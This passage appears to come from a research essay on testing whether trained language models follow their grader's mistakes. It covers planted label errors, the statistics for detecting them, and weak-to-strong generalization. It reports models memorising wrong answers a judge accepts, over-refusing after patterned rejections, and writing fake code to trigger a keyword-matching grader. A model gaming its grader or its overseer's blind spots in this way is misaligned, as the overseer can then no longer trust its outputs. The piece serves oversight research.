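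Suppose the key contains a patterned error: it lists every African country's second-largest city as its capital. A grader-tracking model that trained on "Kenya: Mombasa" and similar entries should answer Alexandria when first asked about Egypt. A memorising model should answer Mombasa for Kenya but Cairo for Egypt, and a truth-tracking model should answer Nairobi and Cairo. If the key instead lists random wrong cities for a random set of countries, the errors are patternless, so no model can predict them for other countries. To score new questions in that case, the tester draws wrong answers by the same random procedure and never shows those answers to the model.

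| | Patterned plants, seen in training | Patterned plants, new items | Patternless plants, seen in training | Patternless plants, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking model | honest rate | honest rate | honest rate | honest rate |
| Grader-tracking model | high | high | high, if it remembers the label | honest rate |
| Memorising model | high | honest rate | high | honest rate |

The grader-tracking and memorising models differ only in the column for patterned plants on new items. A tester who changes a few labels at random and then checks the same questions can learn whether the model memorised those labels, but not whether it follows the grader. Even in the column where the two models differ, a match doesn't show whether the model still knows that Egypt's capital is Cairo.

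Planted errors with no pattern are still useful for comparison. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) made several sets of labels for the same data. One set had errors on random items, and another had them on the longest questions. Models quickly picked up the errors on long questions, while those trained on random errors often kept improving. All the sets had the same error rate, so the difference came from where the errors fell. Yue and Vance built a similar pair of graders. One rejected right answers far more often for eight kinds of question than for the rest, and the other rejected them for a random half of the questions of every kind.

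When the planted errors follow a pattern, the tester can't randomize each question separately but can randomize the pattern, for example by picking a continent at random.

New items also have to be new in substance, because memorisation can look like grader-tracking if the "new" questions are old ones reworded. Yue and Vance found that 324 of the 750 held-out questions in one of their datasets had the same answer as a training question or closely similar wording, so they reported the affected results with and without those questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a similar overlap in a set of mathematics problems generated from templates. Qiu first divided the templates within each difficulty level, but nearly all the original questions behind one part also appeared in the other at a different level.

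### Twenty plants

Say that an honest model matches 5% of plants and a grader-tracking model matches 50%. If the items are independent, the probability of exactly *k* matches among *n* plants is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *p* is the model's match rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 20 plants, the honest model should match one on average and the grader-tracking model ten.

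The tester fixes a threshold in advance, such as five matches. The false alarm rate is the chance that an honest model reaches it, here about 0.3%. The power is the chance that a grader-tracking model reaches it, here about 99%. Twenty plants are therefore enough to tell these two models apart, but far too few to catch a model that follows the key only occasionally and matches 15% of the planted labels, because that model reaches five matches only 17% of the time.

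| Plants | Matches needed | False alarm rate (honest rate 5%) | Power, if the model matches 50% | Power, if the model matches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7.5% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3% | 99% | 17% |
| 50 | 8 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | over 99.9% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold to three catches more weak cases, but it also wrongly flags one honest model in thirteen. Improving both the detection rate and the false alarm rate requires more plants or better ones. Planting popular mistakes leads to more false alarms, because honest models make those mistakes too. If honest models match 15% of the plants, a threshold of five gives a false alarm 17% of the time.

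The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis, uses the full count of matches, whereas a threshold treats five matches and fifteen alike. Each match is ten times as likely from the grader-tracking model (0.50 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of grader-tracking by 10. Each miss multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.50 ÷ 0.95). Four matches and sixteen misses multiply the odds by about 0.35, which favours honesty. Five matches out of twenty multiply them by 6.6, and six by 125. If the tester initially thinks that one model in ten tracks its grader, five matches raise the probability that the tested model does so to about 42%, and six raise it to about 93%.

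These odds compare only the two rates the tester started with. Five matches in 20 is a rate of 25%, a result about seven times as likely if the model's true rate is 15% as if it is 50%. The true rate may be neither, so the tester should report a range as well as a verdict. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are too narrow for small tests. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 11% to 47% for five matches in 20.

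The usual error bars fail when there are no matches, because they shrink to zero width, as if the test had shown that the model never follows the key. A model with a true match rate of 14% has a 5% chance of matching none of 20 plants, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Zero matches in 20 plants therefore rules out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 plants with no matches, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is below 0.05.

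Even 299 planted labels may be too few, because the model has to match none of them. A model with a true match rate of 0.2% would match none only 55% of the time. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculated that a medical test needed 720 items for an 80% chance of showing an error rate below 1%, assuming a true rate of 0.2% and using a slightly stricter confidence limit.

All of this assumes that the tester knows the honest rate, but usually the tester has to estimate it from the twins. Suppose the model matches five of 20 plants and gives the prepared wrong answer on one of 20 twins. If the planted labels had no effect, those six answers could have fallen anywhere among the 40 questions, and the chance that at least five would fall on plants is about 9%. That is much weaker evidence than the 0.3% calculated with a known honest rate. Twins add no errors to the key, so the tester can use many more of them.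 With 200 twins and ten wrong answers among them, the chance of at least five falling on plants would be about 0.6%.

### Plants that resemble each other

Twenty planted labels provide twenty separate pieces of evidence only if the model's answer to one doesn't help predict its answer to another. In the extreme case, the tester writes five versions of each of four questions, and the model always treats the five versions alike. One honest mistake then produces five matches, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.3% to about 19%.

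Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for mathematics problems that shared a template and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Twenty plants from four templates would be equivalent to about five independent ones, and twenty from four repositories to about 17. Qiu measured how often models solved the problems, and matches with planted answers may cluster more or less, so a tester should estimate ρ in a pilot. The main test can't provide a reliable estimate of ρ if it has very few sources. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single repository and calculated 95% intervals by resampling repositories, the intervals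 never contained the true score.

Asking the same planted question ten times gives a better estimate of the model's behaviour on that question, but it is still only one plant. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, error bars that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times as wide as the ones researchers usually report.

Plants in training can also affect one another. Privacy auditors now put many canaries into a single training run to avoid training thousands of models, but *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) both found that interactions between canaries weaken the audit. Both papers respond by making the canaries less alike. That works for patternless plants, but patterned plants have to be alike, because the model can't learn a pattern from unrelated errors. A hundred new questions about African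 capitals would show precisely how far one model had learned one rule, but little about whether it would learn another rule, or learn the same one in a second training run. Yue and Vance trained one model twice with the same grader. Of a set of capitals the model could name, it refused to give 9% after one run and 54% after the other. The tester therefore needs several patterns and several training runs as well as enough questions.

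### When the tester is wrong

The tester's own answers may contain errors. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of a set of estimation problems as possible label errors. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) reviewed 800 questions from a benchmark on British public health guidance and estimated that 5.5% of the whole benchmark was ambiguous or invalid. In most of the invalid questions, one of the supposedly wrong options was as good as the official answer. A tester who planted that option would be planting a right answer, and a truthful model could match it.

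If 5.5% of plants were of this kind and an honest model matched all of them, its overall match rate would rise from 5% to about 10%. With 20 plants and a threshold of five, the false alarm rate would then rise from 0.3% to nearly 5%. Random assignment gives some protection because the same errors should be equally common among the twins, so a comparison with the twins stays fair, unlike one with an assumed rate of 5%.

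Models can help find the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question statistics exam. This method misses any error that the models share with the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its corrected benchmarks, because it rechecked only the questions that some model had failed. So the tester should also check a random sample of the questions where all the models agree with the key. Yue and Vance used a stronger model to judge answers that their key might have wrongly rejected. Human annotators agreed with that model on 93% of the items they settled.

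### Deference on one topic

A model may follow its grader only on medical questions. Suppose 100 plants are spread evenly over ten topics, and a model matches 50% of them on one topic and 5% on the others. It would match 9.5 plants on average and reach the threshold of twelve only about 22% of the time. If the tester instead checked each topic separately and required four matches out of ten, the test would catch the model on the affected topic 83% of the time. An honest model would trigger a false alarm on at least one of the ten topics about 1% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three would raise that to 11%, because each topic would then have about a 1% chance of a false alarm, which adds up over ten topics.

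Overall scores have failed to show such effects. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that two had clearly shifted but the total score had not. Yue and Vance's models stopped answering one category of question, but neither their overall accuracy nor how often they declined to answer overall showed it.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to calculate the sample size beforehand and to allow for multiple tests on the same data. If a tester first suspects a topic after seeing the results, the matches that raised the suspicion can't also confirm it. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had stood out and reported only the results from the new questions. A tester can likewise plant a new set of wrong labels on the suspicious topic.

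## Do wrong labels planted in training carry over to new questions?

Planted errors carry over to new questions when they follow a pattern the model can detect in the question or the answer. Patternless errors mostly change the model's answers only on the mislabeled items. The evidence on patternless errors begins with image classifiers.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten categories would give, compared with about 86% when the same network was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with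 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

A high match rate on planted labels that follow no pattern shows only that the model had the capacity to memorise them, not that it learns everything by memorising. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that networks with this capacity can fit almost anything and still generalise well from real data.

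Networks also learn real patterns before they memorise random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on new pictures peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they memorised the random ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains this order by noting that correctly labelled pictures of frogs all push the network in a similar direction, while random labels push it in different directions and largely cancel out early on. Arpit and colleagues also slowed memorisation with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with little harm to learning from real labels. So a low match rate on planted labels that follow no pattern may only mean that training stopped early.

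Training on random labels can affect how a network later learns other data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) first trained networks on randomly labelled pictures and then on a separate set. The planted answers didn't carry over, but the first round of training sometimes made the second easier and sometimes harder.

### Random plants as a gauge of memorisation

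Two methods plant wrong labels deliberately to measure memorisation. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, use them to estimate how well a classifier will do on new data without a separate test set. They add *m* randomly labelled examples to *n* correctly labelled ones and train on the mixture. For a task with two classes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ *E*(clean) + 1 − 2*E*(random) + (√2 *E*(random) + 2 + *m*/2*n*) × √(ln(4/δ) / *m*),

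where *E*(clean) and *E*(random) are the classifier's error rates on the two parts of the training data, each scored by its own labels.

With two classes, half of the random labels are wrong. A classifier that has learned the real distinction and memorised none of the random labels disagrees with half of them, so 1 − 2*E*(random) is zero. If it has memorised them all, this expression equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The long last term accounts for chance variation and shrinks as *m* grows.

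The proof relies on overfitting. Training pulls the classifier towards the wrong labels it sees, so it should match them at least as often as it would match wrong labels on new examples. With two classes, matching a wrong label means giving the wrong answer, so the match rate on the wrong training labels is an upper limit, apart from chance, on the error rate for new data. That match rate can be estimated as *E*(clean) + 1 − 2*E*(random), where *E* is the fraction of labels the classifier fails to match. If a classifier gets 2% of 50,000 clean examples wrong and fails to match 45% of 10,000 random labels, the estimate is 12%. The allowance for chance adds about 5 points at 90% confidence, so the error rate on new data should be at most about 17%.

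Garg and colleagues prove the bound for training that directly minimises the number of errors, and prove a similar one for linear models under an extra condition. For deep networks, they have to assume that training overfits the planted labels in this way. The bound held in all their experiments. When they trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the lower bound on its accuracy was 79.8% and its actual accuracy was 88.04%. But they had to stop training early, because the bound is useless once a network has memorised every planted label. The bound is also much weaker with more classes. For ten classes, the allowance for chance alone came to 30.7 points.

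In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plant wrong labels in a dataset to find others that are there by accident. During training, a classifier gives each picture a score for every class. The margin is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class. They average this margin over training. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" score, so its average margin is low.

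The margin at which a label looks suspicious depends on the dataset, so Pleiss and colleagues set the threshold by moving some of the training pictures into an invented extra class. With *N* pictures in *c* classes, they move *N*/(*c* + 1), which is about 4,090 for 45,000 pictures in ten classes. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins show what to expect from a wrong label. The method then flags any ordinary picture whose margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the planted pictures' margins. A second run plants different pictures so that those planted in the first run can be checked too.

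This worked well on random errors. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels randomly wrong, removing the flagged pictures cut the error rate on new pictures from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% that a network reached when trained on only the correctly labelled ones. But when the 40% of wrong labels all named the next class in a fixed order, so that every mislabelled bird got the same wrong label, the error rate fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%. If that label is "dog", the network learns that birds are "dogs" 40% of the time, and a bird labelled "dog" no longer stands out. Pleiss and colleagues considered such extreme patterns rare in real datasets, but a tester who plants patterned errors creates them deliberately.

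### Verdicts on single answers

Yue and Vance tested both kinds of error in language models. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when to answer and when to say "I don't know", and they placed errors in some of the graders by hand.

One of the hand-made graders turned each question and wrong answer into a hash, a number with no visible relation to the text, and accepted the answer if the hash fell within a fixed 35% of the possible values. The same wrong answer to the same question therefore always got the same verdict, but nothing in the text indicated which. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the wrong answers its models gave to training questions. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, about what chance would produce. The models had learned which wrong answers earned a reward, but only for the training questions.

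A real judge's mistakes may follow a pattern. To measure this, Yue and Vance took each trained model's wrong answers and compared how often its own judge and other judges accepted them. The model's own judge was 34 percentage points more likely than the others to accept them on training questions, but only 3 points more likely on new ones.

The models memorised these answers through repetition. The first time training returned to a question, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points, and by the fifth time it had risen by 24 to 28. More training steps without more repetition added at most 3 points.

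Correct verdicts on single answers hardly carried over either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and says "I don't know" where the samples agree least, as often as the trained model says it. On a scale of 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. The better-informed graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

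Models trained without an answer key did nearly as well as models trained with one. Their grader rewarded the answer that at least 20 of the model's 32 original samples agreed on, or "I don't know" if there was no such answer. These models scored only 0.2 points lower on average, but 3.4 points lower in one of the six pairings of model and dataset, where Qwen was often confident and wrong.

### Twelve verdicts out of 750

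Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. The judges' normal settings were too lenient to teach a model when to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance tightened them. In the strictest case, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic but rejected it because the strict setting required more than 98%.

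Rejections like this were especially common for former states. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training with any one of four strict judges, it answered "I don't know" for 89–98% of them, but for only 1–6% of the present-day capitals it had been able to name. Qwen refused to name 53–82% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name before training.

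To find out which verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance used the graders that copied a judge's rejections and varied only the verdicts on the twelve right answers about former states among the 750 training questions. The copied judge accepted 35% of answers in the strict version and as many as the answer key did in the lenient version.

| Right answers rejected, out of the twelve | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
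|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| Four | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| Eight | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| Twelve | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each percentage is the share of unseen former-state capitals, among those the model knew before training, that it refused to give afterwards. The comparison is clearest in the lenient version, where the three runs refused 79%, 93% and 100% of these capitals when the grader rejected all twelve answers, and 0%, 1% and 13% when it accepted all twelve. The models that mostly stopped giving these capitals said "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary new questions, and the other models to 8%. The strict results are noisier, with two runs per cell, and Llama refused 31% even when the grader accepted all twelve. A grader that rejects so many right answers makes a model more cautious in general.

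The placement of the rejections mattered more than their number. When Yue and Vance placed about the same number at random, Llama refused 95% of questions about the capitals of former states and 60% of those about the capitals of present-day states. When they rejected whole kinds of question but none about capitals, the models refused at most 2% of the questions about former states' capitals, even though they said "I don't know" to around 70% of new questions overall.

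The models also exaggerated the pattern in the judge's errors. At its strict setting, one judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. Models trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day ones. At its lenient setting, the judge rejected 44% of the right answers about former states, and models trained with it refused only 7% of those questions. Hand-placed errors had a similar effect in another experiment. Rejecting 80% of the right answers to one kind of question raised refusals on new questions of that kind by 39 points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10.

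The models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", which forced an answer to every question. On the former-state capitals that models trained by the four strict judges had refused, Llama's forced answers were right 95% of the time and Qwen's 90%. Setting all twelve verdicts to "reject" by hand gave 95% and 89%.

The judges also tended to reject right answers to questions asking which country a place is in, so Yue and Vance tested the trained models on 2,569 new questions. Models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had been sure of and got right. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because the judges rejected the same answers. When trained on a strict majority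 vote of five judges, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%. Models trained on their own majority answers refused only 11% and 9%.

### Measuring how far an error carries

Yue and Vance compare grader errors using a transfer ratio, which is an error's effect on new questions divided by its effect on the training questions. The ratio is 0 if the effect stays on the training questions and 1 if it is just as strong on new ones. Measured against chance (35%), the hash grader's effect was about 49 points on training questions and half a point on new ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.01.

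| Grader error | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that one judge happens to like | 0.09 |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejected | 0.26 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on eight visible question types | 0.77–0.87 |

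The order is more reliable than the exact values. The 95% interval is −0.20 to 0.35 for the random half of each type and 0.57 to 0.76 for long answers.

Both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, appear at each end of the table, so the direction of an error does not determine whether it carries over. A direct test found no clear difference between the two, although Yue and Vance had expected false rejections to carry over more because false rejections are easier to predict from the question. Errors tied to long answers carried over because a model can lengthen its answer to any question, and errors tied to a question type carried over because a model can recognise other questions of that type.

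A ratio near zero means that an error affects new questions like the ones the grader got wrong about as much as it affects other new questions. The effect on both can still be large. On one dataset, the answer key was too narrow and rejected 37–39% of right answers, spread across all kinds of question. Llama ended up refusing 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything. A tester who looks only for a difference between plants and twins would miss this.

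### Patterns that a model can exploit or avoid

Other reinforcement learning experiments support the distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, concludes that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random errors in the reward slowed learning but hardly changed the final result.

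Wrongly accepting answers that fit a pattern did more damage. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and still mostly did the sums correctly, but they stopped improving too early. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". These models began writing something like computer code and inventing its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Both graders had the same kind of fault, so the damage depended on what the models did to trigger the fault.

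Egashira and colleagues had a grader reject right answers written in a common mathematical format. The models switched to a different format and went on learning, so these patterned rejections caused only a delay. This seems to conflict with Yue and Vance's results. A likely explanation is that a model can avoid the format rejections and still give the right answer, but it can't change whether a question is about a former state. In that case, its best remaining option was to answer "I don't know", which earned half a mark.

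A model can score well in training by memorising wrong answers without learning much that helps it on other problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to some training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. On mathematics, a Llama model's reward rose at nearly the same rate whether none or 90% of the answers were wrong, but its performance on other problems suffered once half or more were wrong.

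### What the experiments leave open

The strongest results come from small models giving short factual answers. Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller models and found that patterned rejections carried over more weakly in those models. Models much larger than 8 billion parameters may be better at spotting a pattern, or better at recognising it as a mistake, but we can't tell which from these runs. Yue and Vance also considered open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on any category, so they had no pattern to test and trained no models.

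Their training recipe also penalized the model for drifting away from its untrained version. With this penalty, 8–17% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 22–94% without it. In two of the runs without the penalty, Llama's accuracy fell by about half. The finding that wrong answers don't carry over to new questions may therefore depend partly on the penalty. In another run without it, a smaller model gave the same invented sentence as its answer to 590 of 718 new questions, and its judge accepted it.

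The main effect was also refusal rather than false statements. None of these graders rewarded a model for following a rule that produces wrong facts, such as naming a country's second-largest city as its capital, so the experiments don't show whether a model would apply such a rule to a new country. Supervised fine-tuning would suit this test better than reinforcement learning because it can train the model directly on wrong answers.

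### Choosing what to plant

A patterned error should apply to most examples of the chosen kind, since a grader that is wrong half the time may have little effect on the model. Similar questions outside the pattern should keep their correct labels, as the present-day capitals did, so the tester can tell a learned rule from general caution. The number of planted labels can be small. Twelve verdicts among 750 questions are 1.6% of the training set, and four were enough to stop Llama from answering most of the category correctly under the strict grader.

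A test of memorisation needs patternless wrong labels to stay the same each time a question comes up, because a model can't memorise a verdict that keeps changing. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redraws its grader's errors each time a question appears, and acknowledges that this doesn't imitate a grader with persistent blind spots. Patternless wrong labels also need repetition, but patterned ones may not. When Yue and Vance trained models with a strict judge on 3,840 questions seen once, the judge's rejections carried over about as strongly as when they used 750 questions seen five times.

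The model may also learn a broader pattern than the tester intended. After training with a strict judge, Yue and Vance's models also refused to name capitals of little-known present-day places. Qwen refused for 61% of those it had known, and Llama for 80%. The category they refused was closer to "capitals of anything that isn't a familiar country" than to "capitals of former states". A tester should therefore include new questions that vary in how closely they resemble the planted ones, and should count refusals and changes of style as well as planted wrong answers.

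## Do models repeat the mistakes their overseers actually make?

Testers plant wrong labels to predict how a model will respond to the mistakes of its overseer, the grader people rely on to supervise it. But the model may treat the overseer's natural mistakes differently from planted ones. In experiments so far, models have repeated natural mistakes that were easy to predict and corrected many of the others. Planted mistakes have predicted this behaviour well only when they followed much the same pattern as the natural ones.

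### A small model teaches a large one

Natural mistakes are hard to study when the overseer is a person, because someone better informed has to find them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model as the overseer. They trained it on questions with the right answers and had it label new questions. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on the right answers to set a ceiling for a model of that size. Pretraining the largest model in the study took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

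They measured how far the student rose above its overseer:

gap recovered = (student − overseer) ÷ (ceiling − overseer),

where each term is a model's accuracy. If the overseer is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its overseer perfectly would recover none of it.

Students almost always did better than their overseers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest overseers but sometimes more than 40% with overseers closer to their own size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

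They still repeated some mistakes. A student that knew every answer would agree with its overseer exactly as often as the overseer was right, but the actual agreement was often higher. On questions with two possible answers, the share of the overseer's mistakes that the student repeats is

(1 + *A* − *w* − *s*) ÷ 2(1 − *w*),

where *A* is the agreement between them, *w* is the overseer's accuracy and *s* is the student's. With an overseer at 70%, a student at 80% and agreement of 78%, the student has repeated about 47% of the mistakes.

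Burns and colleagues also measured how often students matched the overseer's labels when those labels were right and when they were wrong. Larger students matched the wrong labels less often than smaller students did, even though all had been trained to reproduce the overseer's labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least from limited data.

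This result doesn't show that larger models are less deferential, because a student that knows more will repeat fewer mistakes even if no student defers to the overseer. When a question has only two possible answers, any student that gets it wrong gives the same answer as an overseer that got it wrong. A small student may also struggle with the same questions as its overseer. A tester could allow for this by subtracting the mistakes that a model of the same size makes after training on the right answers, much as twins allow for ordinary mistakes in tests with planted labels.

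More training could make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its overseer, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered, but finding that moment requires the right answers. Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the largest student and the smallest overseer, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

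### Mistakes the student can imitate

Burns and colleagues suspected that how much a student copies its overseer's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them, so they tested this with artificial overseers. They represented each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The overseer was a simple classifier given only the first part of the list, and the student was the same kind of classifier given the whole list. The student could therefore imitate the overseer exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

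For comparison, they flipped correct labels at random until the full set of labels was only as accurate as the overseer's. They also made a mixture by randomly flipping some labels from an overseer that used the first 300 numbers.

| Errors in the labels | Student's accuracy on new questions | Student's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the student can imitate exactly | close to the overseer's | well above the overseer's accuracy, but below 100% |
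| Random, at the same rate | well above that of the labels | no higher than the labels' accuracy, since nothing predicts the flips |
| An overseer's errors plus random flips | close to the overseer's before the flips | limited by the random flips |

The student filtered out random errors but not errors it could imitate. When the labels contained both kinds of error, it seems to have removed the random flips and kept the overseer's own mistakes.

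In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made it trivial for ordinary language models to imitate the overseer. They added a sentence to every question saying whether the overseer thought the proposed answer was correct, so the student could reproduce every label by reading that sentence. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the extra confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, though this varied widely between tasks. The students knew as much about the questions as before, but they now had an easy way to predict the overseer.

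Burns and colleagues say one of the main differences between their experiments and human oversight of more capable models is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Their student models had never been trained to predict small models, but language models learn from human writing and may be much better at predicting people's mistakes. That would make it easier for a model to become the human simulator described in the first section.

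### When is it cheaper to correct a mistake?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how a student can correct its overseer's mistakes even though training rewards it for reproducing them. Students tend to treat similar items alike. If a wrongly labelled item has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can fit the wrong label only by getting some of the neighbours wrong. It can therefore fit the overseer's labels better overall by not reproducing the mistake.

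One example is an overseer that labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often, and it gives no label if the counts are equal. A student model that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly. The rule is harder to copy for a student that represents a review's meaning, because it will represent the review similarly to its paraphrases, which may use neither word.

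Suppose the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label. Under further conditions, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error rate ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*),

where α is the overseer's error rate and *d* is how often the student disagrees with the overseer. The number *c* measures how closely the right and wrong labels are connected. If *c* is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. With an overseer that is wrong 10% of the time and a student that disagrees with it 8% of the time, the student is then wrong at most 6% of the time.

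Lang and colleagues tried the two-word rule on real film reviews. Among the negative reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, while the student was wrong only 4% of the time in the worst of five runs. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Their estimate of *c* was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The student therefore corrected the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but repeated them on positive ones, and a tester who planted errors only in negative reviews would have missed the repeated mistakes.

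Much of the later theory studies simpler students, which predict a number from a weighted sum of features. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that such a student inherits the overseer's errors in full within the part of the problem it learns, and suppresses them elsewhere. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses overseers whose mistakes follow a misleading cue, such as one linked to a demographic group, and shows when students outperform these overseers.

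*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations of how a student can outperform its overseer into three kinds. The student may have more capacity, its training may penalise complicated solutions more strongly, or its training may stop before it absorbs the overseer's mistakes. The paper studies a student and overseer of the same kind, with training run to the end, and finds that the number of examples the overseer labels matters.

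Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that an overseer's accuracy doesn't determine what a student will learn from it. For the main type of student they study,

student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of the overseer's error that the student can represent.

The student filters out the overseers' errors that it can't represent. In one example, the overseers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in whether their largest error is of a kind the student can represent. The student's error is 6 when it can represent that error and 3 when it can't.

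Li and Cai also prove that collecting more unlabelled data can't always show which situation applies. In another example, the overseers and students behave identically in two situations, but learning from one of the overseers reduces the error by 3 in the first and increases it by 1 in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using data with known answers. Comparing overseers with each other doesn't reveal a mistake that they all share. These results hold for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

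### Mislabelled photographs

Larger models looked worse in a study of naturally occurring label errors in benchmarks. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, had crowd workers check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

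Northcutt and colleagues examined 50,000 ImageNet pictures and found 1,428 for which most workers agreed on a different label from the original. They then ranked 34 published models on these 1,428 pictures alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the original wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Thirteen models showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet set, correcting the labels hardly changed the rankings.

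The models had not trained on these pictures, so they could not have memorised the wrong labels. Larger models may have learned systematic mistakes from the training labels, such as confusing tigers with cheetahs. Developers may also have chosen designs that scored well on the faulty test labels. Northcutt and colleagues do not determine the cause.

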